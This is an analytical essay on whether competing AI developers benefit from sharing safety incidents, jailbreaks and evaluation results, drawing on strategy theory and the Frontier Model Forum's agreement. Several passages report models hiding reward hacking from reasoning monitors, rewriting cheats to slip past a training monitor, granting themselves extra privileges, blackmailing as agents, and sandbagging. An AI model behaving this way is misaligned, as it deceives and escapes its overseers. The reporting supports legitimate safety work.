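# Sharing Safety Incidents and Evaluation Results Between Competing AI Developers: What the Resource-Based View Says

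## Competing AI developers and the resource-based view of the firm

Companies that build advanced AI models learn a lot about how those models fail by seeing them overstep in ordinary use, collecting the tricks outsiders use to get past safeguards, and testing for dangerous abilities before release. Other companies that build similar models could use much of this knowledge, but nearly all of them are competitors. The resource-based view, a theory of business strategy, explains lasting differences in firms' profits by the resources that some firms have and others lack. Later work extended the theory to resources that exist between firms, such as a regular exchange of knowledge. This extension is the most useful part of the theory for considering whether rival developers could regularly tell each other what goes wrong.

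### The developers and their safety information

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models in late 2026. All three belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the six as the organizations at the frontier of AI development, though the Forum is describing its own members.

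The three leading developers sell similar products to similar buyers. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced Google's new model as one for coding, office work in large companies and cyber defense. A model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful to defenders but dangerous in the hands of attackers, so the same test results can be used both to assess its safety and to sell it.

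Safety information includes incidents, near misses and attack methods. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its limits. Anthropic saw several during internal pilot use of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, which gave itself extra privileges and worked around obstacles destructively. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic noted that the most worrying early behavior had appeared in this internal use and not in its test suite, so a developer has good reason to want a rival's incident records even when the rival's test scores are public. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a training fault that engineers notice before release. Attack methods are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The best known is the jailbreak, a prompt that draws out an answer the developer trained the model to refuse.

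The largest body of material is evaluation results, the outcomes of tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the severity of jailbreaks, and loss of control. It also covers whether the model could tell it was being tested and whether it underperformed on purpose.

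Developers also test their own safeguards. Anthropic tested part of the monitor it uses during training on a set of realistic cheats, and the monitor caught about 90% of them. Its researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheats that the monitor had caught. The model had up to ten rounds and was shown the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the rewritten records fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard. Even so, a rival with a similar monitor would want to know which cheats got through, and so would anyone trying to defeat the monitor. A test also loses its value if a model trains on it. Anthropic therefore keeps some tests private and filters public ones out of its training data using canary strings, which are unique markers that dataset creators add for this purpose.

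### Google's reasoning-penalty case

Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to catch misconduct such as reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model may complete only the part of a task that the grader will check, or state a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepts it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that reading the reasoning can catch reward hacking far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

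*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not for a production model, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model therefore lost reward when it wrote openly about a shortcut. It could avoid the loss by giving up shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and training pushed it towards not mentioning them. The paper gives this case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

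Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's report. Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the features of solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while those the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth (1.26 × 63.6 ÷ 88.8 ≈ 0.90). The penalty hid a good deal of cheating, and there is no sign that it reduced it. In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This comparison rests on two small-scale runs, and the effect in a full-sized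 model could be larger or smaller.

A rival could learn mainly practical things from Google's account, since the general danger was already public. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* had spread the warning from OpenAI's paper that, under enough pressure, models learn to hide their intent in their reasoning and go on hacking. Google's account adds the size of the effect in a leading developer's own training. It also identifies a place to look for the fault, in any scoring code that can read the reasoning, and suggests an easy way to check old runs by counting the hacking words and comparing them with what the solutions actually did.

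All of this would have been useful to Anthropic, which had disclosed a similar error earlier in 2026. Its scoring code could see the written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (rounds of training by reward). The error affected tasks on graphical computer interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Google's figures are relevant to that question but do not settle it, because scoring code that can see the reasoning puts less pressure on it than code that penalizes shortcuts in it, and Anthropic described only the former.

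Disclosure also had a small downside for Google, because a reader used it to compare competing products. Within a week, Cheng had set Google's figures beside results from CoTControl, a benchmark of how well a model can steer its own written reasoning, and observed that Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's. The comparison reflects poorly on Gemini, since a model with such control can more easily mislead the people who read its reasoning.

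### Sharing, reporting and response

Google told everyone at once, which differs from telling a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes three activities that people tend to treat as one.

Information sharing is the continuing, two-way exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Participants share in anticipation of problems, without waiting for a particular event. This depends heavily on trust. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or falling behind competitors.

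Incident reporting is one-way, from a company to a government authority. The company reports when a specific event meets defined criteria, usually because a law or an order requires it to. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, often within hours and with poor information. The affected developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff lead the response and may call in forensic consultants or government agencies.

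Google's case belongs under sharing. No customer used the model, so a reporting rule based on harm would probably not have covered it, and the only response needed was to hide the reasoning from the scorer. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses and other early signals better than compulsory ones, since a duty to report every anomaly would bury the serious cases. As a trade body, the Forum has its own reasons to prefer voluntary channels. For now, though, an early warning that no law compels a company to disclose will reach its rivals only if the company decides to share it, as the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to do for certain kinds of risk.

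### Barney's four tests

The resource-based view makes a developer's decision to share safety information with competitors look odd. Barney (1991), in *Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, gave the theory its standard form. He assumed that firms hold different strategic resources and that these differences are stable over time, and he asked which resources could keep a firm ahead. *The Future of Resource Based Theory* (Barney et al., 2011) counts routines, information and knowledge as resources, so a developer's records of near misses qualify, as do its data centers.

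To give a firm a lasting advantage, a resource must be valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to replace. *Development of the resource based view of the firm* (Lockett and colleagues, 2009) explains that a valuable resource helps the firm exploit opportunities or neutralize threats. A resource is rare if not all competitors have it. Barney gave three reasons why copying can fail: the resource may have grown out of a firm's particular history, nobody may quite understand how it produces its effect, or it may rest on relations among people that an outsider cannot reproduce. A resource is hard to replace if no different resource will do the same job. A resource that is valuable but common only keeps a firm level with its competitors, while one that is valuable and rare but easy to copy gives a lead that soon disappears.

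Google's finding mostly fails these tests. It is valuable, because a developer that can no longer detect its models' shortcuts has a real problem. It was only partly rare, since OpenAI had published the general effect and Anthropic had encountered a similar fault. Anyone who hears a fact can copy it, and a competitor with its own training records could have made the measurement itself. By the theory's criteria, Google gave away very little. It kept the means of finding such faults: the records of old runs, the measuring tools, and staff who think to look.

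Other safety knowledge scores much higher. Anthropic took several months to develop a remedy for blackmail by its models when they acted as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. The remedy used new training data quite unlike the test that had exposed the behavior. A rival that knew the remedy would save those months, and Anthropic would lose any advantage that a better-behaved agent gives it with business customers. The theory therefore predicts that a firm will discuss its faults more readily than its remedies, and its remedies more readily than its training methods.

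Anthropic's report roughly fits that prediction. The company states the 8% figure openly but withholds other passages to protect intellectual property, including one at the end of the paragraph that describes the error and another beside a remark on the nature of its training environments. A single document is weak evidence, but it does show one developer disclosing a safety finding while withholding the commercial knowledge around it.

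### Routines and capabilities

A company's records are easier to copy than its habits. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of the firm on this observation in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. In their account, a firm follows routines, which are repeated patterns of action for getting something done, rather than working out the best course each time. It changes them mostly when they stop giving acceptable results. Routines also act as the firm's memory, because much of what it knows is in the practice of its staff, who can do the work together but could not write all of it down. A firm builds its capabilities, the things it can do reliably, out of routines.

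Anthropic's process for handling newly discovered faults is an example. When monitoring or an audit turns up a subtle problem, staff first look for its root cause. They then build a simple test that recreates the problem and try remedies against it. They take the training data for the remedy from a separate source and keep the monitors that first caught the fault out of the process, so that those monitors can still reliably check for the fault afterwards. A competitor could learn these steps quickly, but carrying them out well is harder because it depends on judging when the root cause has been found. Anthropic has left some known issues alone because it had not yet done the work of finding their root causes. By Barney's tests, the routine is a much better candidate for a lasting advantage than knowledge of any single fault it uncovers.

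### From the firm to the relationship

The resources discussed so far sit inside one firm. In 1998 Jeffrey Dyer and Harbir Singh argued that some of the most important resources extend across firms, and that the relationship between firms deserves study in its own right. Their relational view holds that partners can earn a relational rent, an above-normal profit that they can only create together. They identified four sources of this rent, including knowledge-sharing routines, which they defined as regular patterns of interaction through which firms transfer, recombine or create specialized knowledge.

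Under that definition, only regular sharing counts as a routine. An engineer who warns a friend at another company about a training fault has shared knowledge, but the two companies have no routine. They would have one if named staff on each side exchanged reports of near misses every month, in an agreed format and under agreed limits on use. This would be an interorganizational routine, meaning one that two or more organizations carry out jointly. Collaboration capability is a single firm's learned ability to set up, run and benefit from work with other firms. A firm can use this capability with its next partner, whereas the routine ends with the relationship.

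*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic tried exchanging evaluation results in 2025, when each ran its own internal tests on the other's public models. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's tests had found several areas where its models had room for improvement, and that these generally matched its existing research priorities. This is direct evidence that a competitor's results can be useful, though these were only modestly so because they mostly confirmed what OpenAI already planned to work on. However, developers would have to repeat such tests for the exchange to become a routine. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes a similar criticism of the industry as a whole and calls for lasting systems for coordination and day-to-day operations instead of broad promises to cooperate.

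Dyer and Singh drew many of their examples from carmakers and their suppliers, above all Toyota's. A car-seat supplier does not compete with the carmaker, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell rival models, so cooperation between them is coopetition, in which firms cooperate and compete at the same time. The two versions of the theory then have conflicting implications. If a firm profits from what its rivals lack, it gives up a little of its advantage with each useful warning it sends them. If firms can also profit from what they build together, sending the same warning may benefit the firm enough to make up for that loss.

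The ability to share may itself be a resource of the kind Barney described. It would be valuable if it brought warnings early enough to act on. It would be hard to copy, because trust takes time and a newcomer cannot buy a history of exchanges. It would have substitutes, though, in public reports like Google's and in laws that force disclosure. The main difficulty is rarity, because if all the leading developers belong to the same arrangement, any advantage from belonging is only over developers outside it. A member might still do better than the rest by making better use of what it receives, but that advantage would come from its own skill and not from the exchange. The theory is also limited to profit. Developers may share without seeking a competitive advantage, because they fear a disaster that would hurt all of them or want to prevent harm to the public.

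Dyer, Singh and Hesterly (2018) qualify Dyer and Singh's earlier view. They argue that the benefits of combining different resources can fade over the life of an alliance, and that informal trust and repeated ties, which often help partners create more value, may also lead to poorer performance. A sharing arrangement that works in its first year could therefore stop working later, even if every developer acts in good faith.

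No published study appears to apply the resource-based view directly to the exchange of safety information between AI developers. The nearest work concerns firms that use AI. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that the context an AI agent builds up inside one business process can pass Barney's tests, while the underlying model is a commodity, which would imply that the model itself gives its seller little advantage. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Technology Management* (2025) attributes advantage to unequal access to data and computing power, and to the tacit knowledge of skilled staff. Applying the resource-based view to safety sharing therefore relies on inference from alliances in other industries, with direct evidence only where developers have published what they did. The 2025 study also suggests that the European Union's AI Act may turn good governance from something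 that sets a firm apart into a condition of entering the market. If a law did the same for sharing incidents, every developer would have to take part, so sharing would no longer give any of them an advantage, even if it prevented accidents.

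## How the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement works

The leading developers' main standing channel for sharing safety information is a voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, partly to set up trusted ways of sharing such information, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission* page.

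### The agreement and its three categories

The agreement took about a year to prepare. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), the Forum worked with the members' experts and lawyers to define what companies could share and to set up legal protections. It also tested the idea on public material by helping to notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat intelligence reports. The two companies gave up almost nothing through those briefings, since any rival could have read the originals. The agreement goes further because it covers confidential material.

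The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders know its terms only from the Forum's summaries. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that all members are party to a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The phrase suggests a contract separate from the terms of membership, but does not make clear whether a company could leave the agreement and stay in the Forum.

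Anything a member shares must belong to one of three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs crafted to make a model fail) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, so a member might share the identity of a likely attacker or the technical signs of an intrusion. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously.

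In its May 2026 paper on sharing and reporting, the Frontier Model Forum calls this scope "deliberately narrow". It argues that a short list of topics brings together the people who build defenses, gives them information they can act on and keeps them involved. A vague mandate, it says, could leave them with too many reports of little use. A closed list presumably also helps members comply with antitrust law, since it gives them no reason to discuss prices or products.

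### What a recipient may do with the information

The agreement also limits how a company may use the information it receives. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security.

| Permitted use | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improving systems that detect threats; profiling attackers |
| Safe development of models | Safety-specific development practices, including synthetic training data that addresses known safety gaps |
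| Incident response | Preparing procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Designing safety and security tests, including benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) |
| Safeguards | Improving defenses against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and makes independent evaluations possible |
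| Safety guidance | Internal policies, governance and compliance procedures on AI safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection | Better detection of anomalous behavior, unauthorized access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing gaps in the company's own systems |

Six of the nine descriptions have an explicit limit, such as "for safety and security purposes only". The list does not include making a model more capable or telling customers that a rival's model has a flaw.

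The limit would be hard to enforce. A company that learns how a rival got its model to perform at its best on a hacking test may use the method to test its own model. But the engineers who run that test will still know the method when they next work on a coding product. The Forum has published nothing about how a sender would discover misuse or what penalty would follow.

### One jailbreak, from discovery to use

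Suppose a team at Anthropic finds a prompt that makes Claude write working code for a cyberattack, and suspects that it would also work on other companies' models. The Forum's documents partly describe how Anthropic could share this jailbreak with a rival.

In this example the finder works for the developer. An outsider would first have to get the finding to someone who can act on it. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models before release for many developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Even with FAR.AI's contacts, he finds that companies dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A jailbreak that isn't resolved at this stage may never reach the Forum's channel.

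Anthropic then decides whether to share. A jailbreak that produces attack code qualifies as a vulnerability, while one that produces only rude jokes would probably fall outside an agreement aimed at large-scale harm. However, no published term requires a member to share a qualifying finding or sets a deadline for doing so, so Anthropic could fix its own model before sharing, or say nothing.

To decide how urgent the warning is, the companies need a common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. The Forum proposed one for cyber jailbreaks in November 2026 (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, November 10, 2026). *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method that combines scores for four things: how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to deploy,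 and how easy it is to discover. The Forum argues that without a shared method, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and fix minor problems before dangerous ones.

The rating method is still preliminary. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. No published rule requires members to rate a jailbreak before sharing it. Some of them had also worked on the problem outside the Forum: Anthropic had earlier published a draft severity scale, written with its partners in Project Glasswing, a program that helps trusted security specialists find and fix software flaws. Those partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

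If Anthropic shares the jailbreak, it passes through what the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls "legal and technical infrastructure" for confidential exchange. The Forum has not described this infrastructure in any detail, including whether its staff read and filter the items, whether all five other members receive each one, or whether recipients learn which company sent it. It does say that the agreement brings together the teams who build technical solutions, so the jailbreak presumably goes to engineers who work on safeguards. No public rule covers who else inside a company may see it.

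Suppose Anthropic's warning about a prompt reaches Google. Engineers there may try the prompt on Gemini, add variants of it to their tests, generate synthetic examples to train the model to refuse it, and monitor for users who attempt it. The nine uses cover all of this. It is not public whether Google would then have to tell Anthropic what it found. If Google did not, Anthropic could not tell whether the warning had been worth sending.

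### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported using the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts (requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends) in biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for evaluating models. In May it added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

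These are the Forum's own statements, and it gives no counts. Much of the description would fit either a single repository that one company handed over once or a weekly exchange among all six, but only the second would be a routine in Dyer and Singh's sense. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a collection of working jailbreaks is valuable to attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of items, the number of members that sent any, and the usual delay between finding a flaw and sharing it without telling attackers much.

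An outside test from July 2026 provides a rough check on the agreement's results. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300. xAI is not a member of the Forum, but Google had by then been a party to the agreement for sixteen months.

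Sixteen months of membership had clearly not brought the members' safeguards up to a similar level. This does not show that the channel failed, because nobody knows how Gemini would have done without it, and Google may have known about the attacks without having put a defense in place.

### Members and outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum still had the same six members when Meserole testified on June 4, 2026. Its *Membership* page lists the requirements for new members. A company must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside safety research and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

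The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" for membership if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Even a developer less than a year behind the leaders could therefore meet the technical requirement. If it stayed out, the reason would more likely be its safety record or a lack of interest in joining.

xAI is outside, as are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and the companies that mainly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This matters because an attacker who cannot break one model can try another. Meserole also warned Congress about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, because it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. For Chinese companies there is a further obstacle in export controls. He asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under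 export-control and antitrust law, which suggests that the members still saw doubtful cases more than a year after they signed.

The Forum has planned to share with non-members since at least February 2026, when it said it would run a pilot starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. There is no public sign that the pilot has begun, though it could be confidential. The Forum's *Publications* list, with entries up to July 31, 2026, has no announcement of a pilot or a new member, and the November release on jailbreak ratings does not mention one either.

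Governments are outside the agreement too, though the Forum says it is exploring how to share with them. Many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, and to clarify when information a company volunteers to an agency could become public.

A second group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, plans to set up a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026). Basenor's *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance*, a post on a retailer's blog, lists xAI, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies that launched the alliance on July 27, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that it had more than 120 members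 within about a week. If the exchange opens, xAI could have its own channel for sharing, and Microsoft would have one in both groups. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies also hope to launch a separate standards body by early 2027.

### Misbehaving models and full test results

The three categories suit attacks on models better than models' own failures. When Mythos Preview gave itself extra privileges during Anthropic's internal pilot, nobody was attacking it, so the incident would not count as a threat. It might count as a capability of concern, since model autonomy is one of the Forum's examples. But that category covers what a model can do, and an incident report also has to explain what the model did and why.

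The vulnerabilities category is probably the best fit, because its definition includes weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality". The Forum's examples all involve someone trying to defeat the safeguards, but they are not meant to be complete. The permitted uses include improving systems that detect anomalous behavior, which supports a broader reading of the category.

It is less clear whether the agreement covers Google's reasoning-penalty fault, which involved no attacker and gave the model no dangerous ability. A generous reader could call it a weakness that compromises safety, but a cautious company lawyer could just as well conclude that it has too little to do with the severe risks the agreement is for. Excluding it would leave a gap, because the Forum itself argues that voluntary channels are the best place for near misses. The Forum would not fill that gap through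 formal reporting either, since it described itself at a US government workshop in May 2026 as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

The agreement covers some evaluation results. It clearly covers a finding that a model can help make a biological weapon or break into a network, because that finding describes a capability of concern. The Forum does not mention tests of whether a model deceives its users, notices that it is being tested or underperforms on purpose, although a member could argue that these tests are relevant to autonomy.

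A member need not share its full results, even on a subject the agreement covers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) summarizes a three-tier scheme for biological safety tests, which the Forum published ten days before announcing the agreement. Developers would publish some information, share some only within trusted expert networks and keep the rest private, because details of a test can be dangerous. It is unclear from the summary whether a rival's safety team counts as a trusted network. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem in their 2025 exchange because each ran the tests itself instead of relying on the results its rival chose to share.

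## What competitors gain by sharing safety information

Sharing through the Forum is voluntary, so a company will share only if it expects to benefit. The best-known list of possible benefits is in Dyer and Singh's 1998 paper on the relational view, which names four sources of relational rent: assets that partners build for each other, knowledge-sharing routines, complementary resources and effective governance. Applying the list to AI developers is largely inference.

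### The four sources of relational rent

Relation-specific assets are investments worth more inside one partnership than anywhere else. A parts maker might build a plant next door to its customer, or buy a die that stamps only that customer's part. For two AI developers, such assets could include test software adapted to each other's models, a common format for incident records, or engineers who know how the other company's safeguards behave. Few such assets seem to exist yet. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic relied on existing tests, so it presumably took little investment specific to the pair.

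When competitors share incidents and near misses, knowledge-sharing routines are probably the most promising source of gains, because serious faults are rare at any one company. If each of six developers has a particular fault about once every three years, it will appear in their pooled records about twice a year. A routine might also have brought together the records of similar training faults at Google and Anthropic sooner. Dyer and Singh held that each partner must be able to absorb what the other knows and must have a reason to be open instead of only listening.

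Complementary resources produce more in combination than the partners could get from them separately. A company with a popular consumer chatbot sees kinds of misuse that a company selling coding agents rarely meets, so their records should complement each other. But close competitors tend to resemble one another, which leaves less to combine. In 2025, for example, OpenAI found that Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed its existing priorities. In their 2018 revision of the theory, Dyer and colleagues treat the interdependence of partners' resources as the critical factor in how fast an alliance creates value and how soon it is likely to dissolve. Two developers that swap warnings hardly depend on each other, since either could train and sell its next model alone. Little would hold the exchange together if one lost interest.

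Effective governance means keeping partners honest at a low cost. Partners can rely on a contract that a court will enforce, or on a self-enforcing arrangement, which holds because each side expects to gain more by continuing than by stopping. Dyer and Singh thought self-enforcing arrangements, especially those based on trust, were cheaper and harder for others to copy. Dyer and Powell's *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures* gives some support for this, reporting that trust and information sharing improved the chances of success in publicly funded research ventures in the car industry. An AI developer that misused a competitor's warning would be penalized by receiving no more of them. That works only if the sender can detect the misuse, which would be difficult under the Forum's agreement.

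### Which gains stay inside a partnership

Partners that create value together may fail to keep it. Mesquita, Anand and Brush (2008), in *Comparing the Resource-Based and Relational Views*, studied this problem among American suppliers of parts for farm, construction and industrial tractors. John Deere had invested heavily in training its suppliers. One of its main competitors preferred to choose good suppliers from the market and press them to improve at their own expense, and an executive there asked the researchers why anyone would do otherwise.

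The researchers approached about 500 suppliers and received 253 replies. Each supplier reported how many times a year it turned over its inventory and what share of its deliveries arrived on time, first for a customer it knew well and then for an average customer. The average figure measured what the supplier could do for any customer, and the difference between the two figures measured the gain that only the well-known customer received. For example, if a supplier turned over its inventory 18 times a year for that customer and 11 times for the average one, the exclusive gain was 7 turns.

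Mesquita and colleagues then estimated how strongly four supplier features were linked to each kind of performance. In the table, zero means no link.

| Feature of the supplier | Link with performance for an average customer | Link with extra performance for one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Training in general | 0.185 | −0.041 (not significant) |
| Training together with the customer | 0.028 (not significant) | 0.110 |
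| Equipment and routines specific to the customer | −0.022 (not significant) | 0.262 |
| Informal commitments to exchange information, help each other and divide gains fairly | −0.035 (not significant) | 0.209 |

General training made a supplier better for everyone, so Deere's competitor could benefit from training that others had paid for. Gains exclusive to one customer were associated with investments specific to that customer and with informal commitments. Joint training did less than Mesquita and colleagues had predicted, because its links to general and exclusive gains were too close to tell apart statistically. It seemed to work mainly by leading suppliers to invest in things that suited the one customer. Unexpectedly, suppliers facing more direct competitors performed better for average customers but provided less additional benefit to the particular one.

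The survey covers a single period, so it offers limited evidence of cause and effect, and it does not establish whether the training paid for itself. It also concerns firms that buy from each other, whereas AI developers sharing safety information are competitors. Deere's competitor could benefit from Deere's training only through a shared supplier, but a competitor that learns of a jailbreak from Anthropic benefits at once, and the resulting fix protects all of its customers. Most safety knowledge would resemble general training, which is good for the public but leaves the sender with little exclusive benefit. Test software that two developers had adapted to each other's models would be closer to the specific investments that produced exclusive gains among the suppliers.

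### When every leading developer joins

Even gains that only members receive do not put one member ahead of another. Members may still gain in three ways, by having fewer accidents, protecting their shared reputation, and moving ahead of companies outside the group.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the first two. Each of two developers has a 10% chance each year of an incident that costs it 100 and the other developer 40, perhaps because customers and regulators become wary of both. Receiving information from the other developer cuts that chance to 7%. Sending information costs 1, mostly in staff time and legal review.

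Without sharing, each company expects to lose 10 from its own incidents (10% of 100) and 4 from the other's (10% of 40), for a total of 14. If both share, each expects to lose 7 from its own incidents and 2.8 from the other's, and pays 1 to send its information, for a total of 10.8. Mutual sharing saves each company 3.2 a year. A company that shares and gets nothing back expects to lose 10 + 2.8 + 1 = 13.8, which is 0.2 less than if neither shared.

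| Gain to a company, compared with no sharing at all | The other company shares | The other company does not share |
|---|---|---|
| It shares | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| It does not share | 3.0 | 0 |

Sharing leaves a company better off by 0.2, whatever the other company does. It saves 1.2 (3% of 40) because the other company has fewer accidents, and sharing costs it 1. The other 3.0 comes from receiving information, which a company can do without sending any unless its partner insists on an exchange. A selfish company would share in this example, but even slight leakage could wipe out the gain.

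Sharing is profitable in this example because an incident at one company also harms the other. If an incident cost the other company less than about 33, instead of 40, a company would lose money by sending information. If no harm spread, mutual sharing would still be worth 2 to each company, but each would do better by withholding its own information while the other shared. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party acts in its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

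None of these gains puts one company ahead of the other. The companies may not keep them as profit either, because competitors whose costs fall together often pass part of the saving on to customers through lower prices. Fewer accidents across the industry therefore do not necessarily produce any relational rent.

### The reputation that competitors share

Whether the invented 40 is realistic depends on how much one company's accident hurts the others. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in an industry can share a "reputation commons". A fishery is a commons because a boat that takes too many fish leaves fewer for the others. Similarly, one firm's bad conduct can damage the other firms' reputations if the public judges the whole industry by it.

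Outsiders may judge firms together because they cannot tell the careful ones from the careless, or because a single rule for everyone is easier to administer. The US government could not establish which companies had filled its toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the cleanup. Investors seem to expect firms to be penalized together. Earlier research on product recalls found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall.

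Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested the idea on the American chemical industry. For each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved from their expected values over the following five days. Their sample had 735 companies. The period included the December 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, and the 1989 launch of Responsible Care, a safety and outreach program created by the industry's main association.

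Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of chemicals by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the improvement by adding the time since the disaster to their analysis, and it had no significant effect. Their models explain only 1% to 2% of the movement in share prices, which is unsurprising because so much else affects them.

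After 1989, an accident at a member of the program did less harm to the rest of the industry, but members were no better protected than non-members from the effects of other companies' accidents. Barnett and King therefore describe members as containing the effects of their own accidents. They think this was most likely because members explained their plants and risks to the public, though they did not measure this directly. They also could not determine why companies paid to take part when outsiders got the same protection.

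If AI developers share a reputation in this way, each has a selfish reason to help the others avoid accidents, as in the numerical example. But companies in Responsible Care held plant tours and talked to local officials, while the Forum's exchange is confidential. A confidential warning cannot reassure anyone directly, so it can protect the industry's reputation only by preventing an accident or by letting the companies tell the public that they cooperate.

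Nobody appears to have measured how much an incident at one AI developer harms others, but the effect could be smaller than in the chemical industry. Anyone can compare leading models, and published tests such as FAR.AI's show large differences in how well they resist jailbreaks. A customer who loses confidence in one model can switch to another within days. If a rival's incident brought a company enough new customers to outweigh the harm to its own reputation, the 40 in the example would become a gain, and the company would lose by preventing the incident. Developers with the best safety records might then prefer outsiders to judge each company separately.

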